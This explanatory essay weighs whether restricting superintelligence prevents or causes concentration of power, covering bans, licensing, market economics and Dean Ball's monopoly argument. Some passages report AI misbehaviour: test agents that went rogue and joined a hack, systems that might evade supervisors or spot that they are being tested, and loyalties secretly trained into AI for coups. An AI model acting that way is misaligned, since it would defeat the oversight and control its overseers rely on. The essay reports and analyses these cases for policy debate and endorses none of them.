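# Does Restricting Superintelligence Prevent or Cause Concentration of Power?

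## What would be restricted, and whose power is at issue

Superintelligence is AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they mean to build it within about ten years. Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and legislators have proposed to slow, license or ban its development. Many of their reasons concern safety, but others concern power, including who would own such a system and whether anyone could overrule the owner.

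Supporters and critics of a restriction both fear that one developer will gain too much power. Supporters expect unrestricted development to put one profit-driven company far ahead of everyone else, while critics expect a restriction to give one approved developer a monopoly protected by the state. In November 2026, just before shares in Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, began trading, at least 80 researchers, executives and academics expressed the supporters' fear in a petition against the company. They rejected its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good" (The National, *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, 2026). Later that month, Anthropic's rival OpenAI argued in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI has an obvious interest in that view, although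 the same post proposes limits on how capable superintelligence may become.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models. Legislators often base rules on it because officials can measure it. A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds the most capable models of its time; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the usual American examples. An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, so that others can run and modify it. Publication spreads capability beyond the developer, and nobody can recall the copies. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors. It matters for power because a small lead could grow into a very large one. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in November 2026 that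 forthcoming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a restriction is the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, launched the Statement on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. A short preamble lists harms that worry the signatories, from economic obsolescence and lost civil liberties to human extinction, but does not use the phrase "concentration of power". In a March 2026 notice, however, the institute warned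 that replacing humans in ever more roles would concentrate power in "unaccountable institutions".

*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the Future of Life Institute's press release, lists signatories including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern machine learning, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. Susan Rice, Barack Obama's National Security Advisor, also signed, as did Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories include Prince Harry and Meghan, the papal AI adviser Paolo Benanti, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and five Nobel laureates, among them the economist Daron Acemoğlu. The Statement had more than 50,000 signatures when the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, covered the launch in its newsletter. The Statement's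 own page has since shown 71,390, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, and a listing on the institute's website, from March 2026 or later, gives 134,015.

The broad coalition behind the statement agreed on an aim but didn't specify how to achieve it. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes one signatory, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, acknowledging that the statement is "not an actual detailed policy proposal". The policy writer Dean Ball objected that any working version would need a global body with essentially unchecked power.

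The institute released a poll with the Statement, and two of its figures have been widely quoted: 64% of American adults agreed, and 5% supported the status quo. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reproduces the description that respondents read, which defined "superhuman AI" as systems that "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks". The description added that many researchers think the step up from expert-level AI could take months or even weeks, and that proponents expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks.

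The firm's report paraphrases the four answers respondents could choose: nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, developers should go ahead only after confirming that they can control it and make it safe, development should follow normal business processes, or it should go as quickly as possible. The 64% combines the first two answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* gives the split as 30% for "never" and 34% for "only after confirmation"; the outlet discloses that the institute is a donor to its publisher. The 5% is a narrower group than "the status quo" suggests. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) explains that it includes only those who chose "as quickly as possible". Together with those who chose normal business processes, they make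 up 16%, and Bryson Gillette classed another 16% as ambiguous. When Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told the press that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence", he counted both the ambiguous group and those content with normal business processes as opponents. There is still a majority for caution, both in this poll and in a March 2026 survey of 1,004 likely voters, which found 69% support for a conditional prohibition. That survey was published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a coalition's list of principles for AI.

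In the 2025 poll, about 65% of respondents called concentration of power in whoever creates the technology a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, almost level with extinction and loss of control at 66% each. The list covered only the dangers of building the technology, with no matching item about the power of whoever would enforce a ban. Asked whom they would trust with the decision, respondents put international scientific organisations and national regulators at the top, with the technology companies fourth.

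The respondents also didn't agree on one kind of restriction. About 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause, so many people backed both. The three most popular approaches included both "regulation like pharmaceuticals" and "regulation like software", which are very different rules and put different people in charge.

### Kinds of restriction

The table runs roughly from the mildest measure to the most severe.

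| Restriction | Who decides | Who may still build |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pacing: a developer slows or pauses by choice | The developer | Everyone, including rivals that do not slow down |
| Licensing: a developer must satisfy a regulator before training or releasing a model | The regulator | Developers that win approval |
| Capability ceiling: no developer may pass a set level | Whoever sets and measures the level | Everyone, up to that level |
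| Freeze: every developer halts at its present level | A government, or the developers by agreement | Nobody goes further; each keeps what it has |
| Conditional prohibition: a ban that ends when stated conditions hold | The lawmakers who impose it, then whoever certifies the conditions | Nobody above the line until the ban ends; everyone below it |
| Permanent ban: a ban with no release condition | The legislature, which alone can repeal it | Nobody above the line; everyone below it |
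| International treaty: states bind themselves to one of the measures above | The member governments and any inspectorate they set up | Whoever the treaty permits, and states that stay outside |

A treaty sits at the end because it reaches furthest. It need not be strict: governments could sign one that only requires licences.

OpenAI has recently practised voluntary pacing and proposed a ceiling. In September 2026 it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work, in a year when several heads of AI companies called for a slower pace. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company cited the competitive disadvantage of that pause as a reason for common standards. Under its proposal, developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before building anything more powerful, and the limit would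 rise as safeguards improve and human capabilities grow. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. OpenAI suggests comparing models on a common scale that combines perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next words in a text, with other tests. It addressed the proposal to other leading developers, so the firms subject to the ceiling would initially also set it.

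Under licensing, firms can't decide on their own whether to develop a system. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for pre-development review of highly autonomous systems that are not obviously controllable, by overseers with authority "to understand, prohibit, and override". Such an overseer could stop any developer it distrusts without building AI itself.

A true freeze is rarer than the word "pause" suggests. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. By the definitions above, that was a temporary ceiling, because OpenAI would have had to stop while developers behind it could have caught up to GPT-4's level. A true freeze would require inspectors to hold each developer to a different limit.

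The Statement is a conditional prohibition, though some signatories dislike the label. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures, which makes it sound closer to licensing. Mowshowitz takes it to forbid only work with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. He points out that the Statement's loudest opponents do not expect such work for years, so by their own forecast the rule would hardly affect the industry until then. An earlier essay, *Close the gates to an inhuman future* (2023), argues for a ban that can later be lifted, because humanity can get nearly all the benefits it wants from weaker systems and can still build stronger ones if it judges them safe, but could hardly go back after building them. Neither text specifies who would declare that the conditions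 have been met. No official body certifies scientific consensus, and "strong public buy-in" could mean a referendum or an opinion poll. Whoever certified the two conditions would control when the prohibition ends, and perhaps who starts first.

Legislation tends to combine several of these measures. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced companion bills that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause advanced AI until a new federal department has written safety rules, and then require federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The pause would cover systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. Developers below that threshold would again face a ceiling, while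 those above it would have to stop. Both bills were still in committee after the November 2026 midterms.

Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence as any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The Statement's signatories mean a system that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially everything. The bill's threshold is far lower, which would give officials more room to argue that a given commercial model had crossed it. On its face, the ban applies to every "person or entity", so it authorises nobody to build superintelligence. But the bill would also create a powerful cabinet-level agency to monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence.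 Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

### Market, political power and control

People who argue about "concentration" in AI may mean concentration of the market, of political power, or of control over the AI systems themselves. Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of the industry's sales, compute or capability. Such firms can charge more and lobby harder, but they still answer to courts and police. Political concentration means that a few people can govern or coerce others without effective checks. Those people might work in a ministry, or in a company that no government can restrain any longer. Control over an AI system means the ability to direct it, alter it or switch it off. A few engineers or a general may have that control, or conceivably no human may have it.

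That last possibility is the thesis of *Control Inversion*, a study by the institute's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, which Hardin's press release mentions. It argues that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If Aguirre is right, the company that wins the race would lose control of its product and so gain no lasting monopoly, and the same would be true of an authorised state laboratory. The fear of a corporate or government monopoly assumes instead that the owner stays in control. These premises cannot both be true of the same system at the same time, but someone who does not know which will hold can reasonably worry about both, as the petitioners against Anthropic did in a single sentence.

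A measure can also reduce one kind of concentration and increase another. Suppose that four companies sell models of similar quality and one of them is about to take a clear lead. A government caps AI capability at the present level and exempts only its own defence laboratory. The market stays more evenly divided among the four companies than it would have been without the cap. But the government has the only system above the cap, and if neither courts nor legislators can inspect the laboratory, its leaders have gained power over everyone else. Because fewer people have access to the strongest system, an outsider is less likely to steal or misuse it, but an insider can do so more easily.

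Whether that ceiling was worth imposing depends on what the leading company would have done without it. If the company would have gained a small lead and lost it within a year, the government has created a dangerous monopoly to prevent a brief, harmless lead. If it would have reached superintelligence alone, the exempted laboratory may be less dangerous, or voters may at least have some hope of checking it. Both sides are tempted to compare the other's policy, including its likely failures, with an ideal version of their own, either a ban enforced by incorruptible inspectors or a free market in which a dozen rivals limit one another's power. The essayist Scott Alexander raised this problem with Ball by asking why even Ball's bleak version of a ban would be worse than doing nothing.

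Doing nothing is also hard to describe, because it requires forecasting how fast capabilities will grow and how long a lead will last, and forecasters disagree about both. Government would still be involved. In November 2026 Anthropic was still in a legal battle with the White House, which, according to The National, had demanded that it remove some restrictions on the models that the Department of Defence uses. A ban on superintelligence would still leave a large industry building less capable systems, which *Close the gates to an inhuman future* itself expects to be "very disruptive", so some concentration of power would continue under either policy.

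## The argument that unrestricted development ends in private monopoly

Supporters of a restriction who fear private power usually argue that training the best AI models costs so much that only a few companies can afford it. They expect that once AI systems can do AI research, the company with the best systems will improve them fastest and widen its lead. Its systems would also replace the workers, soldiers and officials whose cooperation rulers have always needed, so its owners could ignore everyone else. The owners would then make their position permanent. High costs and automated research might be enough to create a commercial monopoly, but the owners could rule other people only if the claims about labour and permanence were also true.

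Politicians tend to describe the worry more simply, as dependence on a few companies that nobody elected. People who agree on little else share it. Sanders said that "the new Democratic majority must stop the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs", Common Dreams reported. Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, which warns of lost civil liberties. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained that even Alexandr Wang's warning about self-improving AI left the industry in charge. He wrote that halting the training of new frontier models "would mean taking power out of industry leaders' hands".

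### The cost of training

A developer pays much of the cost of a model before anyone uses it. According to *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), training a foundation model, a large model that customers can adapt to many tasks, is very expensive, while adapting it to each kind of use costs much less and producing each answer costs little. Suppose training costs $1 billion and each unit of use costs $1. A company that sells a billion units has an average cost of $2 a unit, and a rival that sells 100 million has an average cost of $11. The bigger company can profit by charging $3, a price that would bankrupt its rival. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one firm can serve it more cheaply than several could. The effect is stronger in AI because the same model can check code, plan holidays and give health advice, so one training bill covers many markets.

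The cost of building leading models also keeps rising. Korinek and Vipra cite estimates that the compute used for these models grew about fourfold a year over 15 years, and spending on it about threefold. If costs tripled every year and the market didn't grow, companies would soon drop out. But better models attract more customers, and they find it unclear whether costs or expected profits will grow faster.

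Vipra and Korinek's assessment changed as the market did. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), an earlier version of the same paper, they expected the most capable models to tend towards natural monopoly. At the time, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, and Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. User ratings implied that OpenAI's best model would beat Google's only about 55% of the time. The later version describes fierce current competition and treats concentration as a future risk.

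Fierce competition can also end in monopoly, however. If rivals push prices down to the cost of running their models, none of them recovers the cost of training. Korinek and Vipra cite the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which lost money for years until a few survivors could charge monopoly prices. But they note that a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up, whereas people join a social network because others are on it. Economies of scale and customer inertia still make a handful of very large companies likely, but neither is a reason to expect that number to shrink to one.

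### When a lead grows

For a single winner, the argument depends mainly on AI that does AI research. Korinek and Vipra call this an "intelligence feedback loop": a developer with better internal models makes faster progress on the next ones. They attach a condition, which is that the difficulty of further progress must not rise too fast. A simple model makes the condition precise. Let x be a developer's capability and suppose that it grows according to

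dx/dt = k·x^a

where k is a positive constant that sets the overall pace and a measures how strongly present capability speeds up further progress. Two developers follow this equation, and one of them reaches every level a fixed time after the other. The follower's capability today is therefore the leader's capability of, say, six months ago.

If a = 1, capability grows exponentially and the leader stays ahead by a constant ratio, e^(kτ), where τ is the delay. If a is below 1, percentage growth slows and the ratio shrinks towards 1. If a is above 1, percentage growth speeds up and the equation gives infinite capability at a finite date T. The ratio is ((T − t + τ)/(T − t))^(1/(a − 1)), which grows without limit as t approaches T. The table uses k = 1, a starting capability of 1 and a delay of half a year.

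| a | Leader's capability after t years | Leader's capability ÷ follower's at half a year | The same ratio later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | 1.56 | 1.09 after 10 years |
| 1 | e^t | 1.65 | 1.65 after 10 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 6 after 0.9 years, 51 after 0.99 years |

The exponent a determines whether automated research produces a monopoly, because it determines how much a head start matters. When a = 0.5, doubling capability speeds up progress by only 41%, so a six-month lead becomes a smaller and smaller share of what both developers have. When a = 2, doubling capability makes progress four times as fast, so a follower who is still only six months behind eventually lacks nearly all the progress that anyone has ever made. Chips, electricity or data would run out before any real system became infinitely capable, but the leader might be unbeatable long before then.

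The model leaves out many factors, including some that change the delay. Stolen AI models, published research and staff who change employers all shorten it, while a leader that earns more money can buy more chips and lengthen it. The leader's advantage can still matter when the ratio is near 1. With a = 0.5, the absolute gap widens from 0.56 to 2.94 over the period in the table. If one capability were decisive, such as the ability to break into any rival's computers, the leader would be the only one to have it for six months, whatever the value of a.

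In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate whether AI research has passed the threshold. They define algorithmic efficiency by how little training compute a developer needs to reach a given capability. They then ask by what percentage the speed of improvement rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%, with no extra labour or compute. If x stands for algorithmic efficiency, that percentage is a. If a is below 1, progress fizzles out, and if it is above 1, progress becomes what they call a self-sustaining acceleration. They model AI research as a whole rather than a contest between two companies, but the same threshold applies to both.

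Their calculation multiplies three quantities, whose product must exceed 1:

- The return to research effort is about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the main research inputs have each roughly tripled every year.
- The response of capability to algorithmic efficiency is about 6.5 on the scale they use.
- The remaining quantity is the gain in research productivity when models improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks.

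That gain would have to be at least 15% per point. Reports from AI engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents appeared, which puts the product at roughly 0.6. On these figures, the feedback loops are not yet strong enough for automated research alone to let a leader steadily widen its lead, although Cunningham and colleagues think the loops are strengthening.

The 9% figure is weakly supported. It relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity, which vary widely. A survey of technical workers found a gain of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported about four times for its Claude Mythos Preview model. Outsiders also have almost no data on what companies spend on running AI systems for their own research. In a July note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, two of the authors called the calibration "very loose" and said they could not rule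 out a long and rapid acceleration.

A company can also grow by buying compute, which the calculation holds constant. Better models bring in revenue, which buys chips for making still better models. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes such economic loops. In its simulation, full automation of software research and 5% automation of other sectors lead within six years to a singularity, meaning growth without limit. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which others doubt.

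*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, an essay on Hyperdimensional by Dean Ball, the critic of a global ban, forecasts that within a year or two each frontier developer will have an effective workforce of hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. That may matter less than it sounds. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the AI newsletter Interconnects, argues that the more agents a company sets to work on a problem, the more they repeat one another, and predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential.

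Much depends on whether AI progress is limited by a shortage of researchers or by the capacity to run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If experiments remain the bottleneck, a hundred thousand artificial researchers will spend much of their time waiting for chips, and the company with the most chips will have a better chance of winning than the one with the most capable model.

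The acceleration might also be temporary. AI may be good at improving some algorithms and poor at others, and some have little room for improvement. Software that already runs at half its maximum efficiency, for example, can only double. Progress would then surge and stall, and a lead that opened during the surge might later close unless the leader had used the time to lock out its rivals. The lead might also be limited mostly to optimising algorithms, a narrow skill that Cunningham and colleagues distinguish from the broad capabilities that matter to the rest of the economy.

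### What the market shows

So far no company has pulled far ahead of the others. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 lead changes between February 2024 and June 2026, about one every seven weeks. It estimated that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A customer who distrusts the leading companies can therefore use an open-weight model that would have been close to the frontier a few months ago.

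Both figures describe only models that outsiders can test. A company that kept its best system for its own research could be further ahead than any ranking of released models shows, and that lead matters most for automated research. The four-month lag also doesn't help estimate a, because the two-developer model assumes a constant delay whatever the value of a. Open-weight developers could stay four months behind for years, and if a then rose above 1, the same four-month delay could leave them too far behind to catch up.

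The OECD's policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* gives other signs of competition. The number of developers of language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding rose from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number that offered the best available quality at some price rose from two to eight. These eight may not all match the strongest model, because the comparison includes cheap models of middling quality. But those alternatives mean that a company that overcharges soon loses customers who can manage with something weaker.

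Quality-adjusted AI prices fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026, according to the OECD. Falling prices are hard to reconcile with an existing monopoly, but they are poor evidence about a future one, because companies also cut prices when they sell at a loss to outlast their rivals. Customers may not pay less overall either, because companies charge by the token, a fragment of text, and AI agents use far more tokens per task than chatbots do.

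Revenue, investment and chips look more concentrated. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, 39% of spending on generative AI went to ChatGPT, 30% to Microsoft, whose products ran on OpenAI's models, and 7% to Google. Those figures are old, and the OECD says market-share data remain hard to obtain. Revenue also excludes free use of open-weight models and doesn't determine who can afford the next training run. Outside investors pay for most of what AI developers spend, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so a company with modest sales can keep competing for as long as investors believe in it.

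The five largest American technology companies spent $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast that they will spend $660 billion in 2026. Very few newcomers could match that, which supports the claim about high costs. But the five are spending partly to beat one another. The total shows how expensive it is to compete, but it would be much the same whether one company came to dominate or all five ended up evenly matched.

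The supply of compute to AI developers is concentrated. Nvidia had about 90% of the 2023 market for graphics processors, the chips most developers use for AI, and three companies had 74% of the cloud market. Nvidia supplies all the leading developers, so its dominance gives none of them an automatic lead, though Nvidia could choose whom to supply first in a shortage. The cloud companies worry competition economists more because they also invest in AI developers and build their own models. Korinek and Vipra pointed out in 2024 that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while developing competing models, and could have used that position to cripple OpenAI.

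This fits an oligopoly in which a few rich companies compete hard. It would become a monopoly if automated research passed the threshold or if investors funded only the leader. Neither had happened by the summer of 2026.

### Rule without workers or soldiers

A commercial monopoly is still far from political control. A ruler who orders troops to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will obey, officials who will pay them and workers who will keep the electricity on. Any of them can refuse, which limits even dictators. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI that could do these jobs would remove this limit, so a small group could seize power with hardly any human help.

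They describe three ways this could happen. Leaders might openly demand AI systems loyal to them personally, as when a president insists that military robots obey him rather than the law. Someone inside a developer might instead train a secret loyalty into systems that other people, including armies and ministries, then rely on. If those systems helped build the next generation, they could pass the loyalty on. Finally, a few people might have exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's and use it to plan, hack or design weapons before others can respond.

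Secret loyalty matters most to the argument about private monopoly, because companies have no armies. A chief executive who wanted to overthrow a government would need either weapons or hidden control over the systems that operate the government's weapons. Exclusive access depends on the size of the lead, which depends partly on a. The three authors worry about presidents and generals as well as company executives. They recommend audits for hidden loyalties, rules against using AI in coups and wider sharing of powerful capabilities, none of which requires halting development.

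Ball accepts part of the economic version of this argument, although he opposes most proposals to regulate AI. In an interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he said that economic growth has roughly tracked human wellbeing because capital and labour needed each other, and that AI could upset that balance. In the dark future he described, a few people own AI companies or collect rents, and most others do what work they still can for one another in something like a gift economy. People lose their bargaining power without a coup, because nobody needs to hire them, which is close to the dependence that Sanders fears.

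Ball is more sceptical that armies will give AI control. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that governments might hand most military decisions to AI to keep up with faster rivals, and that a single system, or whoever commanded it, could then take over. Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy in the White House, replied that the American military was struggling to use AI at all. He expected the military to take 15 to 20 years to connect its equipment, and some nuclear submarines will stay in service until the 2050s. Wiblin answered that a government could let AI make the decisions without replacing the submarines. Ball thought no democratic leader would have a reason to do so, but Wiblin pointed out that someone who wanted to seize power would have a strong reason.

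Slow procurement is somewhat reassuring about old equipment, but less so about new drones built for AI from the start. It also does little to stop a company from turning a lead into lasting control in other ways. The leader could spend its profits on more compute, or offer its best models only to favoured customers. The OECD warns that such selective access can favour large incumbents in cloud computing, cybersecurity and finance. A company might also become so important to the treasury, hospitals and army that no government would dare to shut it down.

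The claim that the monopoly would be permanent is the least well supported part of the argument. The company would have to prevent theft of its models, retain its best researchers, stay ahead of foreign rivals, and avoid a takeover by the state. It would also have to stay in control of its own systems, which Aguirre doubts anyone could do. Korinek and Vipra say only that concentration would "likely translate" into an unprecedented accumulation of power if developers reached artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any cognitive task a person can. They do not model how that power would last.

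### Competition and existing law

OpenAI's claim that competition prevents concentrated power is part of a broader objection to restricting development, which is that companies already face rivals, courts and competition authorities. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry into partnerships between AI developers and large cloud companies, and that July the American, British and European competition authorities issued a rare joint statement about AI. Authorities can block mergers and forbid exclusive contracts. Legislators could go further without stopping research. Korinek and Vipra suggest that a law could require developers to share research results, or give outsiders quick access to the leading company's best tools, so that its rivals also benefited from the feedback loop.

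Supporters of the argument reply that the law may act too late. Companies have already found ways around merger control. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of Inflection AI, a smaller developer, and paid $650 million for a licence, which achieved much of what a takeover would have done. Even when an authority undoes a merger, the buyer may already have the seller's secrets. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI regulation in general has a similar problem, because it concentrates on systems already in use, when the choices that matter have spread too widely to reverse.

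Another gap in competition law is that a developer could pull ahead through its own automated research without buying another company and perhaps without breaking any rule. American law punishes companies that exclude rivals unfairly, but it lets a company win by making a better product. Courts might also act too late, because large competition cases take years and, in the example with a = 2, the leader goes from 2 to 51 times its rival's capability in about six months.

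If a stays below 1, however, authorities have time to watch the market and intervene when they see abuse. The OECD warns that acting early may hamper innovation, while acting late may let concentration become entrenched. Compulsory sharing would also give powerful capabilities to people who might misuse them. Legislators would have to pass a sharing law before one company pulled ahead, because that company would then have the money to fight it and the strongest reason to do so.

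## The argument that a ban creates a single authorised developer

A ban on superintelligence would stop a leading company from turning automated research into a lasting monopoly. But Dean Ball argues that the ban would create a dangerous monopoly of its own, because someone would have to be allowed to do the research that everyone else had to give up. He first made the argument on X in October 2025, just after the Statement on Superintelligence appeared, and developed it in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate on Liron Shapira's podcast.

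At the time, Ball was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and had recently left the White House, where he helped write the government's AI Action Plan. He now works for OpenAI. According to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball As AI Policy Battle Intensifies*, he was to start on 6 July 2026 as head of Strategic Futures, a new team that helps the company's leaders decide their policy on frontier AI. A ban would cost OpenAI a great deal, so there is reason to be wary of what he says about bans today, but he made this argument about eight months before he announced the job.

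The argument has five steps:

1. The ban ends only when somebody shows that superintelligence is safe.
2. Nobody can show that by speculation. Researchers have to build the system, or at least big parts of it, and test it in a constrained setting.
3. Because the ban stops everyone else, only a specially authorised group may do this work.
4. That group has a monopoly. Ball said it might be "a global governmental cartel of some kind".
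5. Whoever controls the monopoly could use it to rule everyone else.

Ball said little about the last step in his opening statement, but later in the debate he called tyranny his main nightmare, ahead of losing a technological race to China. He imagined something like a medieval state, in which a few people control a tool of violence, a middle class lives off its legal privileges, and a large underclass has hardly any say in its own life. He thought this "very likely" and said that many forms of regulation, including licensing, would make it likelier. He also doubted that states would ever agree on a ban, but the five steps assume that they do.

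### Bans with and without an end

Ball objects to the condition for lifting the ban. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange in which Ball wrote that if the Statement "had just said 'we shouldn't do this ever' I would have remained silent". The "until proven safe" part concerned him because he did not see how existing research could continue under it. This surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had supposed that the drafters added the condition as a compromise, to make the Statement more appealing to people like Ball. Mowshowitz suspects that Ball would have objected to a permanent ban too.

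Ball's position is at least consistent. Nobody has to work out when to lift a permanent ban, so nobody needs an exemption to do that research. The Sanders–Casar bill would impose such a ban. Other proposals are harder to classify. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, an essay from June 2026, calls for an international prohibition because "there is no technical solution in sight" that would keep people in control. That reasoning could support either a permanent ban or one that ends when a solution is found.

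A conditional ban need not authorise anyone either. The Statement sets conditions for ending a prohibition but does not require anyone to meet them. Legislators could forbid everyone, including government laboratories, from building superintelligence and wait for evidence from work on weaker systems. If the evidence never came, the ban would be permanent in practice, and Ball said he could have let a permanent ban pass. An authorised developer would appear only if a government wanted the ban to end and made an exception to end it sooner. That is quite likely, because a ban with stated conditions for ending gives companies and generals something to lobby for.

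In his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, which he writes independently of his job at Anthropic, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that any ban on superintelligence could last for ever, because he thinks enforcement would be too imperfect. He prefers a restriction that applies again at each new level of capability, with a regulator weighing the danger of the next step against what would be lost by waiting. Nobody would have to certify superintelligence as safe once and for all, but developers would still need permission at each stage, so the question of who gets it would keep coming up.

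### What researchers can learn from weaker systems

Siméon Campos, a researcher on AI risk, told Ball that developers can prove a system safe before they build it. Mowshowitz also disagrees with Ball, but he thinks that nobody will ever "prove" a superintelligence safe and that the realistic aim is to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The more researchers can learn from theory, weaker models and parts of a system, the less they would have to build to reach that level.

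Theoretical work has already produced some discouraging results without anyone building a superintelligence. Tegmark told Ball about a paper he wrote with three MIT students on recursive scalable oversight, a popular plan in which each generation of AI helps people supervise the next, more capable one. He said that control failed 92% of the time in their most optimistic scenario. A reassuring result would have been less convincing, because a real superintelligence might evade its supervisors in a way that the paper's model left out.

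Experiments on weaker systems have the same problem. Nobody should trust a method with stronger models if it fails to control today's, but even a method that succeeds a thousand times may still fail on a system clever enough to recognise that it is being tested. These experiments can therefore provide better evidence for keeping a ban than for lifting it. Existing models provide plenty of failures to study. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's test agents went rogue and took part in a hack, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans*. Since these were test agents, the episode also casts doubt on the "constrained setting" in which Ball expects an authorised group to study something far more capable.

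Tegmark also said that before a company may start building a nuclear reactor, it must calculate that a meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. Engineers can attempt this calculation because they know a good deal about how reactors fail, but nobody knows as much about superintelligence. Ball replied that such rules are more complicated in practice, because official guidelines also push companies towards some technologies and away from others. He had already objected that regulators do not usually ask anyone to prove a negative. For example, an aircraft maker has to show that the metal in its turbine blades meets a technical standard, rather than prove that its plane will never crash. It may also have to show that information about risks reaches the right people inside the company.

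The aircraft example counts partly against Ball's second step, because the regulators in it learn much of what they need from the parts. An AI developer could likewise test long-term memory in one model and planning in another. But the danger may come from combining them, since a model that plans well can't carry out a year-long plan if it forgets everything overnight.

Carlsmith puts much of his hope in using AI systems to do safety research. A ban would have to allow for this by giving researchers enough computing power and access to capable models. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose enhancing human intelligence first and leaving the problem to the smarter people who result. Carlsmith guesses that this would take more than a decade if it depended on biological brains, and that even those people might eventually have to experiment on real AI systems.

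Ball is probably right that somebody must build a prohibited system before anyone can be confident about what such systems are like. But many universities and companies could first do years of useful research without special permission, so a government could impose a ban without immediately appointing an authorised developer.

### Approving and building

Even when the time comes to build superintelligence, the body that permits development can be separate from the organisations that do it. Carlsmith makes this point in reply to Ball. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. More than one company may make aircraft, and manufacturers still experiment with new designs.

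In his version for AI, several companies in the same country continue to compete and keep their trade secrets. Before a company takes a potentially dangerous step, it gives a regulator a safety case, which is a documented argument that the step is safe enough. The regulator's staff must be neutral and must not pass the company's methods to its rivals. If they approve, the company builds and owns the system. The regulator controls no AI of its own.

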